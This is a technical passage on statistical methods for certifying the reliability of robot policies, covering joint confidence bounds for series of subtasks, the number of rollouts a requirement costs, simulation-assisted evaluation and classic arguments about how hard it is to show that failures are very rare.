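The joint bound is an example of a general method from reliability engineering. In *Confidence Intervals for the Product of Two Binomial Parameters*, Buehler (1957) looked for one-sided intervals for the product of two small probabilities. If these are the failure probabilities of a part and its backup, their product is the chance that both fail. Buehler observed that many intervals are more or less reasonable, but that fixing a set of inequalities and requiring the shortest intervals makes the solution unique. The paper included tables for 90% and 95% confidence.

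In its general form, the method starts by ranking all possible outcomes from the weakest evidence of reliability to the strongest. For five subtasks, an outcome is a list of five success counts. After observing an outcome, the developer calculates, for every combination of five success probabilities, the chance of an outcome ranked at least as high as the observed one. Combinations for which this chance is above α remain plausible. The bound L is the smallest product of the five probabilities among the plausible combinations (strictly, the largest value that none of these products falls below).

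The proof of soundness resembles the one for the Clopper-Pearson bound. L is at most the product of every plausible combination, so it can exceed the true product only if the true combination isn't plausible. In that case, the true combination has probability at most α of producing an outcome ranked at least as high as the observed one. Outcomes ranked that high have total probability at most α, so L exceeds the true product with probability at most α. Among sound bounds that never fall as the outcome's rank rises, L is the highest. For a single subtask ranked by its success count, L reduces to the Clopper-Pearson bound.

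The outcomes of a single subtask are naturally ranked by success count, but with several subtasks the developer has to choose a ranking. Ranking by total failures gives the value of 0.924 in the example, while ranking by the product of the observed success rates gives about 0.928. The product ranking puts 15 failures in one subtask slightly below three failures in each of the five, because 285/300 is 0.9500 and 0.99⁵ is 0.9510.

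Ranking by total failures works poorly when sample sizes differ a lot. Suppose one subtask has 100 rollouts and another has 10,000. One failure in the small sample gives an estimated product of 0.99 and L = 0.953. Two failures in the large sample give a higher estimate, 0.9998, but a lower L, 0.938. *A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability* (1991) gives several similar examples, in which the interval becomes longer as the point estimate rises.

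The developer must choose the ranking before seeing the results. Computing the bound under several rankings and reporting the highest is valid only if the developer splits the error allowance among them. Ranking by an estimate of the product is the traditional choice, but Lloyd and Kabaila (2010), in *Letter to the Editor*, point out that it typically uses large samples inefficiently. They report that ranking by an approximate confidence limit avoids this. However, the resulting bounds need not be nested, so a 99% bound can be higher than a 95% bound from the same data.

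A 2010 paper that had rediscovered the method prompted their letter. They believe the method stayed virtually unknown outside the reliability literature for more than 40 years because it was originally illustrated with a system that had a backup.

Many researchers in that literature studied series systems, which, like a chain of subtasks, succeed only if every component does. An early RAND report, *Approximate Confidence Limits for the Reliability of Series and Parallel Systems*, derived limits from component tests with a large-sample approximation. The simpler Lindstrom-Madden method treats the data as tests of the whole system, with as many tests as the smallest component sample and a success rate equal to the product of the observed component rates. In the example, this gives 285.3 successes in 300 tests. The beta-distribution form of the Clopper-Pearson formula, which accepts fractional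 counts, then gives L of about 0.925.

Harris and Soms (1980), in *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems*, justified this shortcut by extending a result of Sudakov. Harris and Soms (1991), in *Theory and counterexamples for confidence limits on system reliability*, then presented counterexamples to some of the earlier results, including their own. Their numerical examples with two components indicated that the results still hold at the confidence levels people use in practice. The bound from total failures is better suited to a certificate because it has a short proof that covers every confidence level, and here it is only 0.001 looser.

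### Why branching plans are harder

The general method searches for the smallest plausible product, and a search that misses it gives a bound that is too high. Li illustrates this at 90% confidence with two components, one that passes all six of its tests and another that passes all eight. The correct joint bound is 0.1^(1/6) = 0.681. An optimiser might stop at 0.85 for both components, which is plausible because it gives a 10.3% chance of passing all 14 tests, and report the product, 0.7225. If the true values are 0.8 and 0.9, the true product is 0.72 and the chance of passing all 14 tests is 11.3%, so the reported bound is wrong more often than the permitted 10%.

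Li's algorithm therefore approaches the bound from below. It divides the space of all combinations of component success probabilities into boxes. In a series system, both the product of these probabilities and the chance of a high-ranking outcome rise with each probability, so both are greatest at the corner of a box where every probability is highest, and least at the corner where every probability is lowest. If the chance of an outcome ranked at least as high as the observed one is too small even at the highest corner, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it divides the box further. At every stage, the smallest product at the lowest corner of any remaining box is a valid lower bound, so the user can stop at any time.

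| Tests passed (90% confidence) | Unadjusted product | Union bound | Joint bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 and 8 of 8 | 0.511 | 0.417 | 0.681 |
| 4 of 6 and 7 of 8 | 0.198 | 0.144 | 0.315 |

The joint bound is 63% higher than the union bound in the first case and more than twice as high in the second. The harder of the two calculations took 2,904 subdivisions and about 0.3 seconds. But Li tested the algorithm only on one and two components, and names the number of components as the main unresolved obstacle. With five components tested on 300 rollouts each, there are 301⁵ possible outcomes, or about 2.5 trillion, and the boxes have five dimensions instead of two.

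A simple chain needs no such search when outcomes are ranked by total failures, but a branching plan usually does. Suppose a robot can leave a room by either of two doors, with probabilities a and b, and must then complete a different subtask behind each door, with success probabilities c and d. The task succeeds with probability ac + bd. A policy that uses the first door more often may use the second less often, so an increase in a can lower the total. The corners of a box then no longer give the extremes, and the algorithm needs more demanding calculations. Li derives such calculations for systems of this type but has not tested how fast they run.

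The developer can still use the imaginary runs to get a simple bound if no run visits the same subtask twice. The developer follows the plan through the recorded results, using each subtask's first rollout in the first imaginary run, its second rollout in the second run, and so on. The number of successful runs then gives a Clopper-Pearson bound on the whole plan's success probability. The bound is valid if the order of the rollouts was fixed in advance, but the method leaves most rollouts unused for any subtask that few imaginary runs reach.

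### When the estimates decide the plan

The five subtasks discussed so far were known before the tests. In the framework of Neary and colleagues, an optimiser chooses the meta-policy using the estimated success rates of all available subtasks. It therefore tends to choose subtasks whose estimates are too high.

If ten separate routes all have success probabilities just below 0.95, the chance that at least one passes the joint test can be as high as 29%, the same as for ten versions of a single policy. The optimiser will then recommend that route. Computing valid bounds for only the five subtasks on the recommended route doesn't fix this, because any of the other routes could also have passed by chance and been recommended. The bounds have to hold simultaneously for every candidate the optimiser could have chosen.

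The developer can arrange this without new data in two ways. One is to divide α among all candidate subtasks and use the resulting bounds in any plan. The other is to divide α among all candidate plans and compute a joint bound for each. Suppose the route has five stages with a choice of two subtasks at each, which makes ten subtasks and 32 routes. If no rollout fails, the first approach gives each subtask a bound of 0.982 and each route a bound of 0.915, the product of its five subtask bounds. The second gives each route an allowance of 0.16% and a joint bound of 0.979.

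The joint bounds are much higher despite the larger number of candidates, because dividing α loosens the bounds only with the logarithm of the number of shares. However, separate subtask bounds remain valid if the developer later adds a new route through the same rooms, as long as the entry states still match, while a joint bound applies only to the plans listed in advance.

If rollouts are easy to collect, the developer can instead freeze the chosen plan and test its five subtasks on fresh rollouts, just as they would test a chosen policy. The developer then doesn't have to adjust the final bound for the rejected candidates.

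### Error allowances in larger models

The same problem arises on a larger scale in statistical model checking of Markov decision processes. The labyrinth's high-level model is a Markov decision process with one unknown probability per subtask, while others have thousands of unknown probabilities.

In the standard procedure described by Meggendorfer and colleagues, the program divides the total error allowance equally among all transitions (the possible moves from one state to the next) and computes a Hoeffding interval for the probability of each. It then solves the model for the best and worst values that the intervals allow. By the union bound, all the intervals are correct at once with the required confidence, so the true value lies between the best and worst values with at least that confidence. Since the intervals cover every action, the result also holds for a plan the program selects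 afterwards.

Each lower bound loosens slowly as the number of unknown probabilities grows, because it depends on the logarithm of its share of the total error allowance. With a thousand unknown probabilities and a total allowance of 5%, each one gets 0.005%, and 300 rollouts without a failure still give a lower bound of 0.968. But the bound is looser at every step, so the loss accumulates along a path through the model.

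Meggendorfer and colleagues used benchmark models to compare the standard procedure with several improvements at 90% confidence. They calculated how many samples each method needs in the worst case to estimate all the probabilities to a given precision.

| Change to the standard procedure | Average factor by which samples fall | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson instead of Hoeffding | 1.28 | 1.44 |
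| One estimate where an action has only two outcomes | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Independent-sample rule instead of the union bound | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Merging chains of transitions | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| Ignoring movement inside closed loops of states | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| Combined changes, with the corrected Wilson interval | 1.75 | 3.09 |

The independent-sample rule saves about 1%, consistent with its tiny effect on the five subtasks. Merging chains helps much more. If one transition always follows another, the program samples the two together and estimates their product directly, which requires one fewer estimate and avoids multiplying two pessimistic values. Merging all five labyrinth subtasks would mean testing the whole route. If 300 runs all succeeded, the bound would be 0.990, the same as with the joint method, but it would not apply to other routes.

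The largest improvement came from ignoring probabilities that don't affect the answer. If every path from a state leads to the goal, for instance, the program doesn't need to estimate how likely each path is. In a second experiment, Meggendorfer and colleagues compared how many samples the improved and standard methods needed to reach the same precision on nine questions. The standard method needed 2 to 134 times as many, and at the top of that range it needed 61,140 samples where the improved method needed 455.

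Some of these comparisons start from very poor estimates. On one model of a wireless network, the standard procedure used almost 2.5 million samples to produce an interval 0.91 wide, which is nearly useless because a probability can only range from 0 to 1. The improved method needed 179,046 samples for an equally useless interval. This is a 14-fold reduction, but it doesn't show that either method can produce a useful estimate with a reasonable number of samples.

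### Tolerating a few wrong bounds

Requiring every bound to be correct may seem too strict when there are hundreds of separate tests. The two-level method of Schnitzer and colleagues uses a theorem that allows some bounds to be wrong. The method bounds the share of tasks that a policy handles well enough, and its guarantee applies to new tasks from the same unknown distribution as the tested ones.

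Suppose the developer tests n tasks, with an error allowance of β for each task's bound. Let B be the required performance and k the number of tasks whose bounds fall below it, so that n − k tasks appear to be good enough. The developer then picks a number K, no larger than n − k, and relies on only K of those bounds being correct. The theorem states that, with confidence 1 − δ, the policy reaches B on at least a share 1 − ε of all tasks, where ε solves

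P(at most n − K of n tasks fall short, if the share falling short is ε) = δ/(n + 1) − P(fewer than K of the n − k bounds are correct)

The left-hand side is the chance that a random sample of tasks looks this good when a share ε of all tasks is inadequate. The right-hand side is the error allowance that remains after accounting for the possibility that too many bounds are wrong. Dividing δ by n + 1 corrects for trying every value of K from 0 to n and reporting the best result.

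In their experiments, Schnitzer and colleagues set β to 0.0001 and δ to 0.01. Suppose all 200 sampled tasks have bounds above B. The chance that at least one of the 200 bounds is wrong is about 2%, far above the allowance of 0.01/201, or about 0.005%, so requiring all 200 to be correct gives no guarantee. The chance that three or more are wrong is only about 0.00013%, which is within the allowance, so the developer can take K = 198. The equation then gives ε of about 0.071, which means the policy reaches B on roughly 93% of tasks.

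Instead of tolerating errors, the developer can use a stricter β. With β = 10⁻⁷, they can require all 200 bounds to be correct, and the certified share rises to about 95%, but the bound for a task with 1,000 flawless rollouts falls from 0.991 to 0.984. Neither choice is better in general, but the developer must fix β before the rollouts, while they can choose K afterwards.

When some tasks fall below B, the theorem's formula uses the usual error probability β for each of the remaining n − k bounds. This can be too low, because a bound that is too high is more likely to end up above B. Counting possible errors among all n tasks would be safer, and with β = 0.0001 it would change the result very little.

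The experiments covered a grid world with two slippery bridges, two simulated robots whose mass and size varied, and a navigation problem in which each task was a different temporal-logic formula. In the grid world, Schnitzer and colleagues used 200 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each. They repeated every experiment ten times and compared the average certified share with an estimate from ten million rollouts per environment. The certified share was always below the estimate and usually close to it, especially where the policy was reliable on most tasks. These results show that the bounds are tight enough to be useful, though ten repetitions are too few to confirm a 99% confidence level.

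With the same data, the new method gave higher bounds than an earlier one that estimates every transition probability in the grid world and divides the error allowance among them. The difference grew on a larger grid, where the earlier method had to divide its allowance among more transitions, while the new one uses only the outcomes of whole rollouts.

The theorem describes the share of tasks on which a policy performs well, so a few tasks with wrong bounds lower that share only slightly. In the labyrinth, one wrong bound can invalidate the bound for the whole task, because every run has to pass through all five rooms. If four bounds are correct and nothing is known about the fifth subtask, its success probability could be zero, and so could that of the whole task.

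## How many rollouts does a requirement cost?

Estimating a policy's success probability to within one percentage point can take 18,445 rollouts, but showing that it is at least 0.99 can take as few as 299. The number needed depends on the kind of claim, how far the policy exceeds the requirement, and whether the developer tests the parts of a task or the whole task.

### Estimating p to within a margin

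Suppose a developer wants an interval that extends at most ε on either side of the point estimate. The two-sided form of the Okamoto bound gives each side half of the error allowance α, and the number of rollouts is

n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this gives the 18,445 rollouts that Budde and colleagues calculated, while Clopper-Pearson requires at most 9,701. For the same margin, Clopper-Pearson requires about 1,900 rollouts at an observed success rate of 0.95 and about 500 at 0.99, so a pilot that shows a high success rate can eliminate most of the rollouts.

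The margin ε enters the formula squared because chance variation in an observed success rate shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the margin takes four times as many rollouts. Under the Okamoto bound, a margin of 0.1 requires 185 rollouts and a margin of 0.001 requires 1,844,440.

### Flawless rollouts for a threshold

For a subtask requirement, the bound for a flawless record, L = α^(1/n), only has to reach p0. It does so once p0ⁿ is at most α, and taking logarithms gives

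n = ln α / ln p0

rounded up to a whole number.

| Required probability p0 | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

The number of rollouts grows much faster with the required success probability than with the confidence level. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% cuts the permitted risk of error by a factor of 50 but multiplies the number of rollouts by only 2.3. Raising the required success probability from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the permitted failure rate by a factor of 10 and also multiplies the rollouts by 10, as does each further nine.

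The difference comes from the two logarithms. When p0 is close to 1, −ln p0 is almost equal to 1 − p0, so n is roughly ln(1/α)/(1 − p0). For p0 = 0.99, every 230 additional successful rollouts, with no failures, divide the risk of a wrong acceptance by ten.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this kind of test as well established, with typical applications in mechanical and electrical engineering. Heart valve manufacturers also use it to test components for fatigue. According to *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023), they most often have to show 90% reliability at 95% confidence, which requires testing 29 units without a fracture.

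### The chance that a good policy passes

The table gives the smallest possible tests, and good policies often fail them. For example, 459 rollouts with no failures certify p ≥ 0.99 at 99% confidence. A policy with p = 0.995 fails half as often as the requirement permits, yet it passes this test just 10% of the time, since 0.995⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.10. To pass 95% of the time, a policy would have to fail less than once in 8,900 rollouts, which is about 1/90 of the permitted failure rate.

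Using a larger sample and allowing a few failures makes a good policy more likely to pass. Every test in the next table certifies p ≥ 0.99 at 99% confidence, so a policy with a true success probability below 0.99 has at most a 1% chance of passing any one of them.

| Rollouts | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at p = 0.995 | Chance of passing at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 459 | 0 | 10% | 63% |
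| 662 | 1 | 16% | 86% |
| 838 | 2 | 21% | 95% |
| 1,307 | 5 | 36% | over 99% |
| 2,010 | 10 | 58% | over 99% |
| about 4,660 | 31 | 95% | over 99% |

For a policy with p = 0.999, 838 rollouts are enough for a 95% chance of passing. A policy with p = 0.995 needs more than five times as many. Further training can therefore take fewer resources than further testing, especially if the policy is only slightly better than required. The developer has to choose a row before the first rollout, as with any fixed-sample test.

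The heart valve tests show the same effect on a smaller scale. A component that survives 99% of the time passes the 29-unit test with probability 0.747. A 46-unit test that allows one fracture gives the same assurance about bad components, but this component passes it with probability 0.922.

Reliability engineers plot the chance of passing a test against the true reliability, which gives an operating characteristic curve. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the office that oversees operational testing for the US Department of Defense, recommends using these curves to judge whether a test is adequate. Robot developers could do the same before running the robot, since the whole curve can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

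A sequential test needs fewer rollouts on average than a fixed-size test. Suppose the test compares success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.995, with a 1% risk of wrong acceptance and a 5% risk of wrong rejection. For a policy whose true success probability is 0.995, the sequential test takes about 2,700 rollouts on average by Wald's approximation, while the fixed-size test takes 4,660.

### Testing the parts or testing the whole

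Suppose a developer must show with 95% confidence that the five-room detour succeeds with probability at least 0.95. If no rollout fails, the developer can do this by running the whole route 59 times. Each run crosses all five rooms, so the test contains 59 rollouts of each subtask, or 295 in total.

If the developer tests the rooms separately, the joint bound from total failures also needs 59 rollouts per subtask. The union bound needs far more. It divides the 5% error allowance among the five rooms, so each one has to reach 0.99 at 99% confidence, which takes 459 flawless rollouts. (The exact fifth root of 0.95 is 0.9898, which would lower this to 449.)

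| Test of the five-room task | Rollouts of each subtask | Total subtask rollouts | Chance of passing if all five policies have p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 complete runs | 59 | 295 | 74% |
| Separate tests, joint bound | 59 | 295 | 74% |
| Separate tests, union bound | 459 | 2,295 | 10% |

Testing the subtasks separately saves no resources here if a subtask rollout uses as many resources as the same part of a complete run. It also assumes that the tests of different subtasks are independent and that the subtasks' entry states are representative. Testing complete runs requires neither assumption.

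The union bound requires more extra rollouts as the number of subtasks grows. With ten subtasks, each would need 1,033 flawless rollouts, or 10,330 in total, while 59 runs of the whole task would still be enough. The total grows slightly faster than the square of the number of subtasks, because each subtask has to meet a stricter requirement with a smaller share of the error allowance.

Testing subtasks separately is worthwhile when the same subtasks appear in many tasks. Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence overall, a success probability of at least 0.95 for all 32 routes through five stages with two subtasks each. Each route then gets 1/32 of the 5% error allowance and needs 126 runs with no failures.

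- Testing every route from start to finish takes 4,032 complete runs, or 20,160 subtask rollouts.
- Testing each subtask 126 times and computing a joint bound for every route takes 1,260 subtask rollouts.
- Computing a separate bound for each subtask takes 517 rollouts per subtask, or 5,170 in total, and those bounds also cover five-subtask routes that the developer invents later.

The second option needs one-sixteenth as many rollouts as the first because every subtask appears in 16 routes, and the developer tests it once instead of 16 times. Both kinds of reduction still depend on entry states that represent every route, as in the new labyrinths of Neary and colleagues.

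Reliability engineers, by contrast, usually test components because they cannot test the whole system. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, treat testing the complete system as the standard approach for software, but note that it may be infeasible, for instance because the components may not all be available at the same time. *The design of optimum component test plans* (1994) also describes inference from component tests as common practice where system tests are not feasible.

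Much of this literature looks for the cheapest component test that keeps the risks of false acceptance and false rejection small. *An Optimum Procedure for Component Testing* (Mazumdar, 1977) limits the chance of accepting a series system whose reliability is below one threshold and the chance of rejecting one whose reliability is above a second, higher threshold. Its rule accepts the system if the total number of component failures is at most a fixed number k. The joint bound in the table follows the same principle, with k = 0.

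### Combining complete runs with subtask tests

A developer can combine complete runs with separate rollouts of each subtask. The probability that m complete runs and n rollouts of each subtask all succeed is R^(m+n), where R is the product of the subtasks' success probabilities. If all succeed, 20 complete runs and 39 further rollouts of each room therefore support the same claim as 59 complete runs, provided that all the tests are independent and that each policy performs equally well in both kinds of test. The 20 complete runs would also give some warning if that last assumption were badly wrong.

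The calculation is harder when some tests fail. In *Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests*, Maranzano and Spall (2024) find the reliabilities that make all the observed component and full-system results most probable. They illustrate the method on an aircraft-missile system and a cooling system that rarely fails.

Component tests can tell us less than the same number of system tests. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) combined ten system tests with component tests for a three-component system. It concluded that component tests improve the estimate less than a full-system test would, but help most when system tests are scarce. We would expect the same from the formula for flawless records, where one complete run gives as much information as one rollout of every subtask, because a test of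 one component gives no information about the other two.

### Dividing a budget among subtasks

If no subtask fails during testing, the subtask with the fewest rollouts determines the joint bound, so the developer should test every subtask equally often, even if some require more resources per rollout than others.

Easterling, in *On the design of component test plans based on system reliability objectives*, also found that equal numbers of tests minimise the total cost under his limits on both risks, in his case for series systems that may have failures during the tests. He criticised the usual practice of setting a reliability goal for each component and designing a separate test for each, because it ignores how precise the resulting system estimate will be. The union bound works the same way, and it can require many rollouts as a result, such as the 459 per room.

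Systems with backups need an unequal split. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, consider every set of components whose joint failure brings down the system. They add up the tests of the components in each set and call the smallest of these sums N_min. If no test fails, the system's failure probability is at most

ln(1/α) / N_min

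at confidence 1 − α. In a chain, each subtask is such a set by itself, which leads back to equal numbers. In their example of five components, the fifth has no backup, while the other four cause a system failure only in certain combinations. With 20,000 tests, the best plan gives 8,000 to the fifth component, 4,000 to each of the first three and none to the fourth, so N_min is 8,000. Dividing the tests equally among the components on one shortest working path gives only 6,667. At 95% confidence, the bound on the failure probability falls from 0.00045 to 0.00037, with no increase in the total number of tests.

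Rollout costs do affect how best to divide the rollouts if the developer uses the union bound, perhaps because the subtasks will appear in unknown future tasks. When every subtask has a flawless record and an equal share of α, the cheapest plan makes each subtask's number of rollouts inversely proportional to the square root of its cost per rollout. Suppose a rollout in one room costs four times as much as a rollout in any other. Running 270 rollouts in that room and 539 in each of the others supports the 0.95 claim for the whole route and costs about 10% less than running 449 in every room.

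A developer who wants a precise estimate instead of a certificate should concentrate on the weak subtasks, since their results vary most. A subtask with p = 0.96 should get about twice as many rollouts as one with p = 0.99 if rollouts of both take the same resources. Nobody knows these probabilities at the start, so *Test plan allocation to minimize system reliability estimation variability* (2004) proposes testing in rounds and allocating each new round based on the results so far. A confidence bound for the final data would have to account for the influence of earlier results on the sample sizes.

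### What robot researchers run today

In simulation, a few hundred or even a few thousand rollouts are usually practical. Neary and colleagues' entire training run for the grid labyrinth, about 1.5 million steps, took 25 minutes on a laptop. Far fewer rollouts are practical on real robots.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands, 89 of which report experiments on a real robot. Of those 89, 19 do not state how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. Fifteen successes in 15 trials give a lower bound of 0.82 at 95% confidence, so a typical test in this field could not establish p0 = 0.9 even if every trial succeeded.

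The survey recommends about 100 real rollouts for each reported success rate, which keeps the 95% interval within ±10 percentage points. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 simulated episodes per task for the same reason, although its own evaluation uses 10. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) treats 100 trials as a strict limit and looks for the most informative test conditions within it. These numbers of trials suit research papers but are too small for a requirement of 0.99, since 100 rollouts without a failure support a requirement of only 0.97.

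Comparing policies also takes many rollouts. *Physical AI* calculates that a test needs about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 0.6 and 0.7. The survey of robot hands calls for 57 matched pairs of trials to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, assuming the two policies get different results in 30% of pairs. Its full proposal, which nobody has yet carried out, takes 942 real rollouts to compare two policies on three tasks, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs and scoring.

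At the same rate of one minute per subtask, the union-bound test of the five-room task would take 38 hours and the 59 complete runs about 5 hours. A large project could do either. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* mentions nearly 2,700 real rollouts, though they were spread over many tasks and policies. Automation can also help. The survey cites AutoEval, which tests policies on a real robot arm and completed about 850 episodes in 24 hours with three human interventions.

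### Replacing some real runs with simulated ones

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few real runs with many simulated ones in a method called SureSim. They recreate each real test scene in the simulator and run the policy in both, which produces a set of matched pairs. They then run many more scenes in simulation only. Their estimate of real performance is

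average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

For example, if the simulator's average score is 0.80 over thousands of scenes, and real scores in the matched pairs average 0.05 lower than simulated ones, the estimate is 0.75. The second term corrects the simulator's bias, so the estimate is right on average even with a poor simulator. However, a poor simulator makes the correction uncertain, because the differences between real and simulated scores vary a lot from scene to scene. SureSim turns the combined data into a confidence interval with a betting method similar to the confidence sequences used for repeated looks.

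The experiments used a Franka robot arm and about 120 real objects, most of them toy kitchen items. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested whether it could do the same with other objects. A rollout earned partial credit for steps such as grasping the object. For each object, they averaged the scores of five real rollouts from different starting positions and compared this with the average score over 100 simulated starting positions. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72.

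Adding up to 700 simulated objects to 60 paired objects (300 real runs) reduced the average width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width with real runs alone would have required over a third more objects, so SureSim saved slightly more than 25% of the real testing.

The researchers also tested π0, a general-purpose robot policy that they had trained further on seven objects, with the following results.

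| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

Leaving out one difficult starting position removed the benefit entirely. The simulator correctly predicted that this position was harder, but not which objects would cause trouble in the other three. Badithela and colleagues explain that simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores. If both kinds of score vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5.

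This condition is hard to meet for a policy worth certifying. If a policy succeeds in 99% of real runs, its results hardly vary, and a single simulated run per scene helps only if it disagrees with the real run in fewer than about 1% of scenes. To do that, the simulator would have to predict most of the individual failures. The savings of 20% to 25% come from policies with much more variable scores and probably don't carry over to a requirement of 0.99.

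The guarantee also assumes that the additional simulated scenes come from the same distribution as the real ones. In the experiments, the additional scenes came from a separate library of 3D objects because, according to the researchers, no large enough collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The researchers removed kinds of object that had no real counterpart, but the reported intervals are still reliable only to the extent that the two sets of objects resemble each other.

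Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, object that matched pairs are hard to obtain and may be impossible without a reliable way to reproduce a real scene. Their method needs no pairs. It computes a confidence sequence from real outcomes only and uses a collection of simulators to choose the bets. Each simulator supplies a predicted average score and a predicted variance, and simulators that have predicted the real outcomes well get more weight in the next bet. Bad simulators lead to poor bets and a wide interval, but the interval's guarantee still holds. In their experiments, the intervals were 51.6% narrower than those of earlier methods, and about 32% narrower with at most 30 real samples.

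With this method, even a perfect simulator would not reduce the number of real runs below the number needed when every run succeeds. Each success multiplies the evidence against a candidate success probability q by at most 1/q, so ruling out values just below 0.99 at 95% confidence still takes at least 299 real successes.

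## What does it cost to certify that failures are rare?

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy succeeds at least 99% of the time takes at least 299 rollouts. Requirements for dangerous failures are often much stricter, and the number of rollouts needed is inversely proportional to the allowed failure rate. The failure rate, q = 1 − p, is therefore easier to work with for such requirements.

### The rule of three

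If n rollouts all succeed, the failure rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, a bound called the rule of three. A policy with failure rate q succeeds in all n rollouts with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). If q is 3/n or more, the policy's chance of succeeding every time is therefore at most e⁻³, or 0.0498, which is just under 5%. The rule is slightly too cautious for small n. With 10 rollouts, it gives a bound of 0.30, while the exact bound is 0.26.

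If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, and the 99% bound is about 4.6/n. One failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

| Permitted failure rate | Flawless rollouts needed (95%) | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 5.7 years |
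| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A policy that fails half as often as permitted passes any of these tests only 22% of the time (e^(−1.5)).

### Two impossibility arguments from 1993

Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

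Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test software against a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. They assume that the software fails with the same small probability on every input. The average time to the first failure is then 10¹⁰ hours, which would take 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement, through a test with no failures, would take three times as long. Budgets for expensive fault-tolerant systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

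Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which is that testing may be feasible for a system that receives few inputs in use and that a computer can test quickly, because the number of inputs determines the size of the test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that gets one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing instead of a million years. They set this case aside because flight software handles ten or more inputs per second. A subtask requirement is closer to the exception, since it applies to each attempt and a simulator may run an attempt much faster than a robot can.

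Repairing the software after each failure doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. On that trend, the program would meet the aviation requirement once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the program's current average time between failures, and by the 130th it was 70 times. They also warn that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. That warning seems to apply even more to a neural network, since retraining it on one failure can change its behaviour on any input.

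Adding a backup policy also helps less when both policies tend to fail from the same starting states. If two policies each fail once in a thousand attempts and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million. But suppose 1% of starting states are hard, and each policy independently fails in 10% of attempts from those states and never from the others. Each policy still fails once in a thousand attempts overall, but both fail once in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Both papers reject the independence assumption for separately written programs, and Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason.

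Their own main argument is Bayesian. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another t₀ hours without one. The observer must therefore see 10⁹ failure-free hours before giving even odds to another 10⁹. Similarly, with a uniform prior on p, the chance that n flawless rollouts are followed by n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half.

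Faster computers have since weakened the argument from testing time. A thousand simulators running in parallel at one minute per rollout would finish three million rollouts in about two days. Looking back, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible. They also object to being credited with a fixed numerical limit, because what is feasible depends on the system and the evidence. But they argue that once such testing is possible, other doubts dominate, such as whether the test equipment and the program that scores the results are completely trustworthy. That doubt is severe for a claim of one failure in a million, because a simulator whose failure rate is wrong by one in ten thousand is accurate by most standards, but its error is a hundred times the permitted rate.

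### How many miles must a car drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a self-driving car would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death, by the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

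| Claim about the car | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, none observed | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate shown to be lower, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

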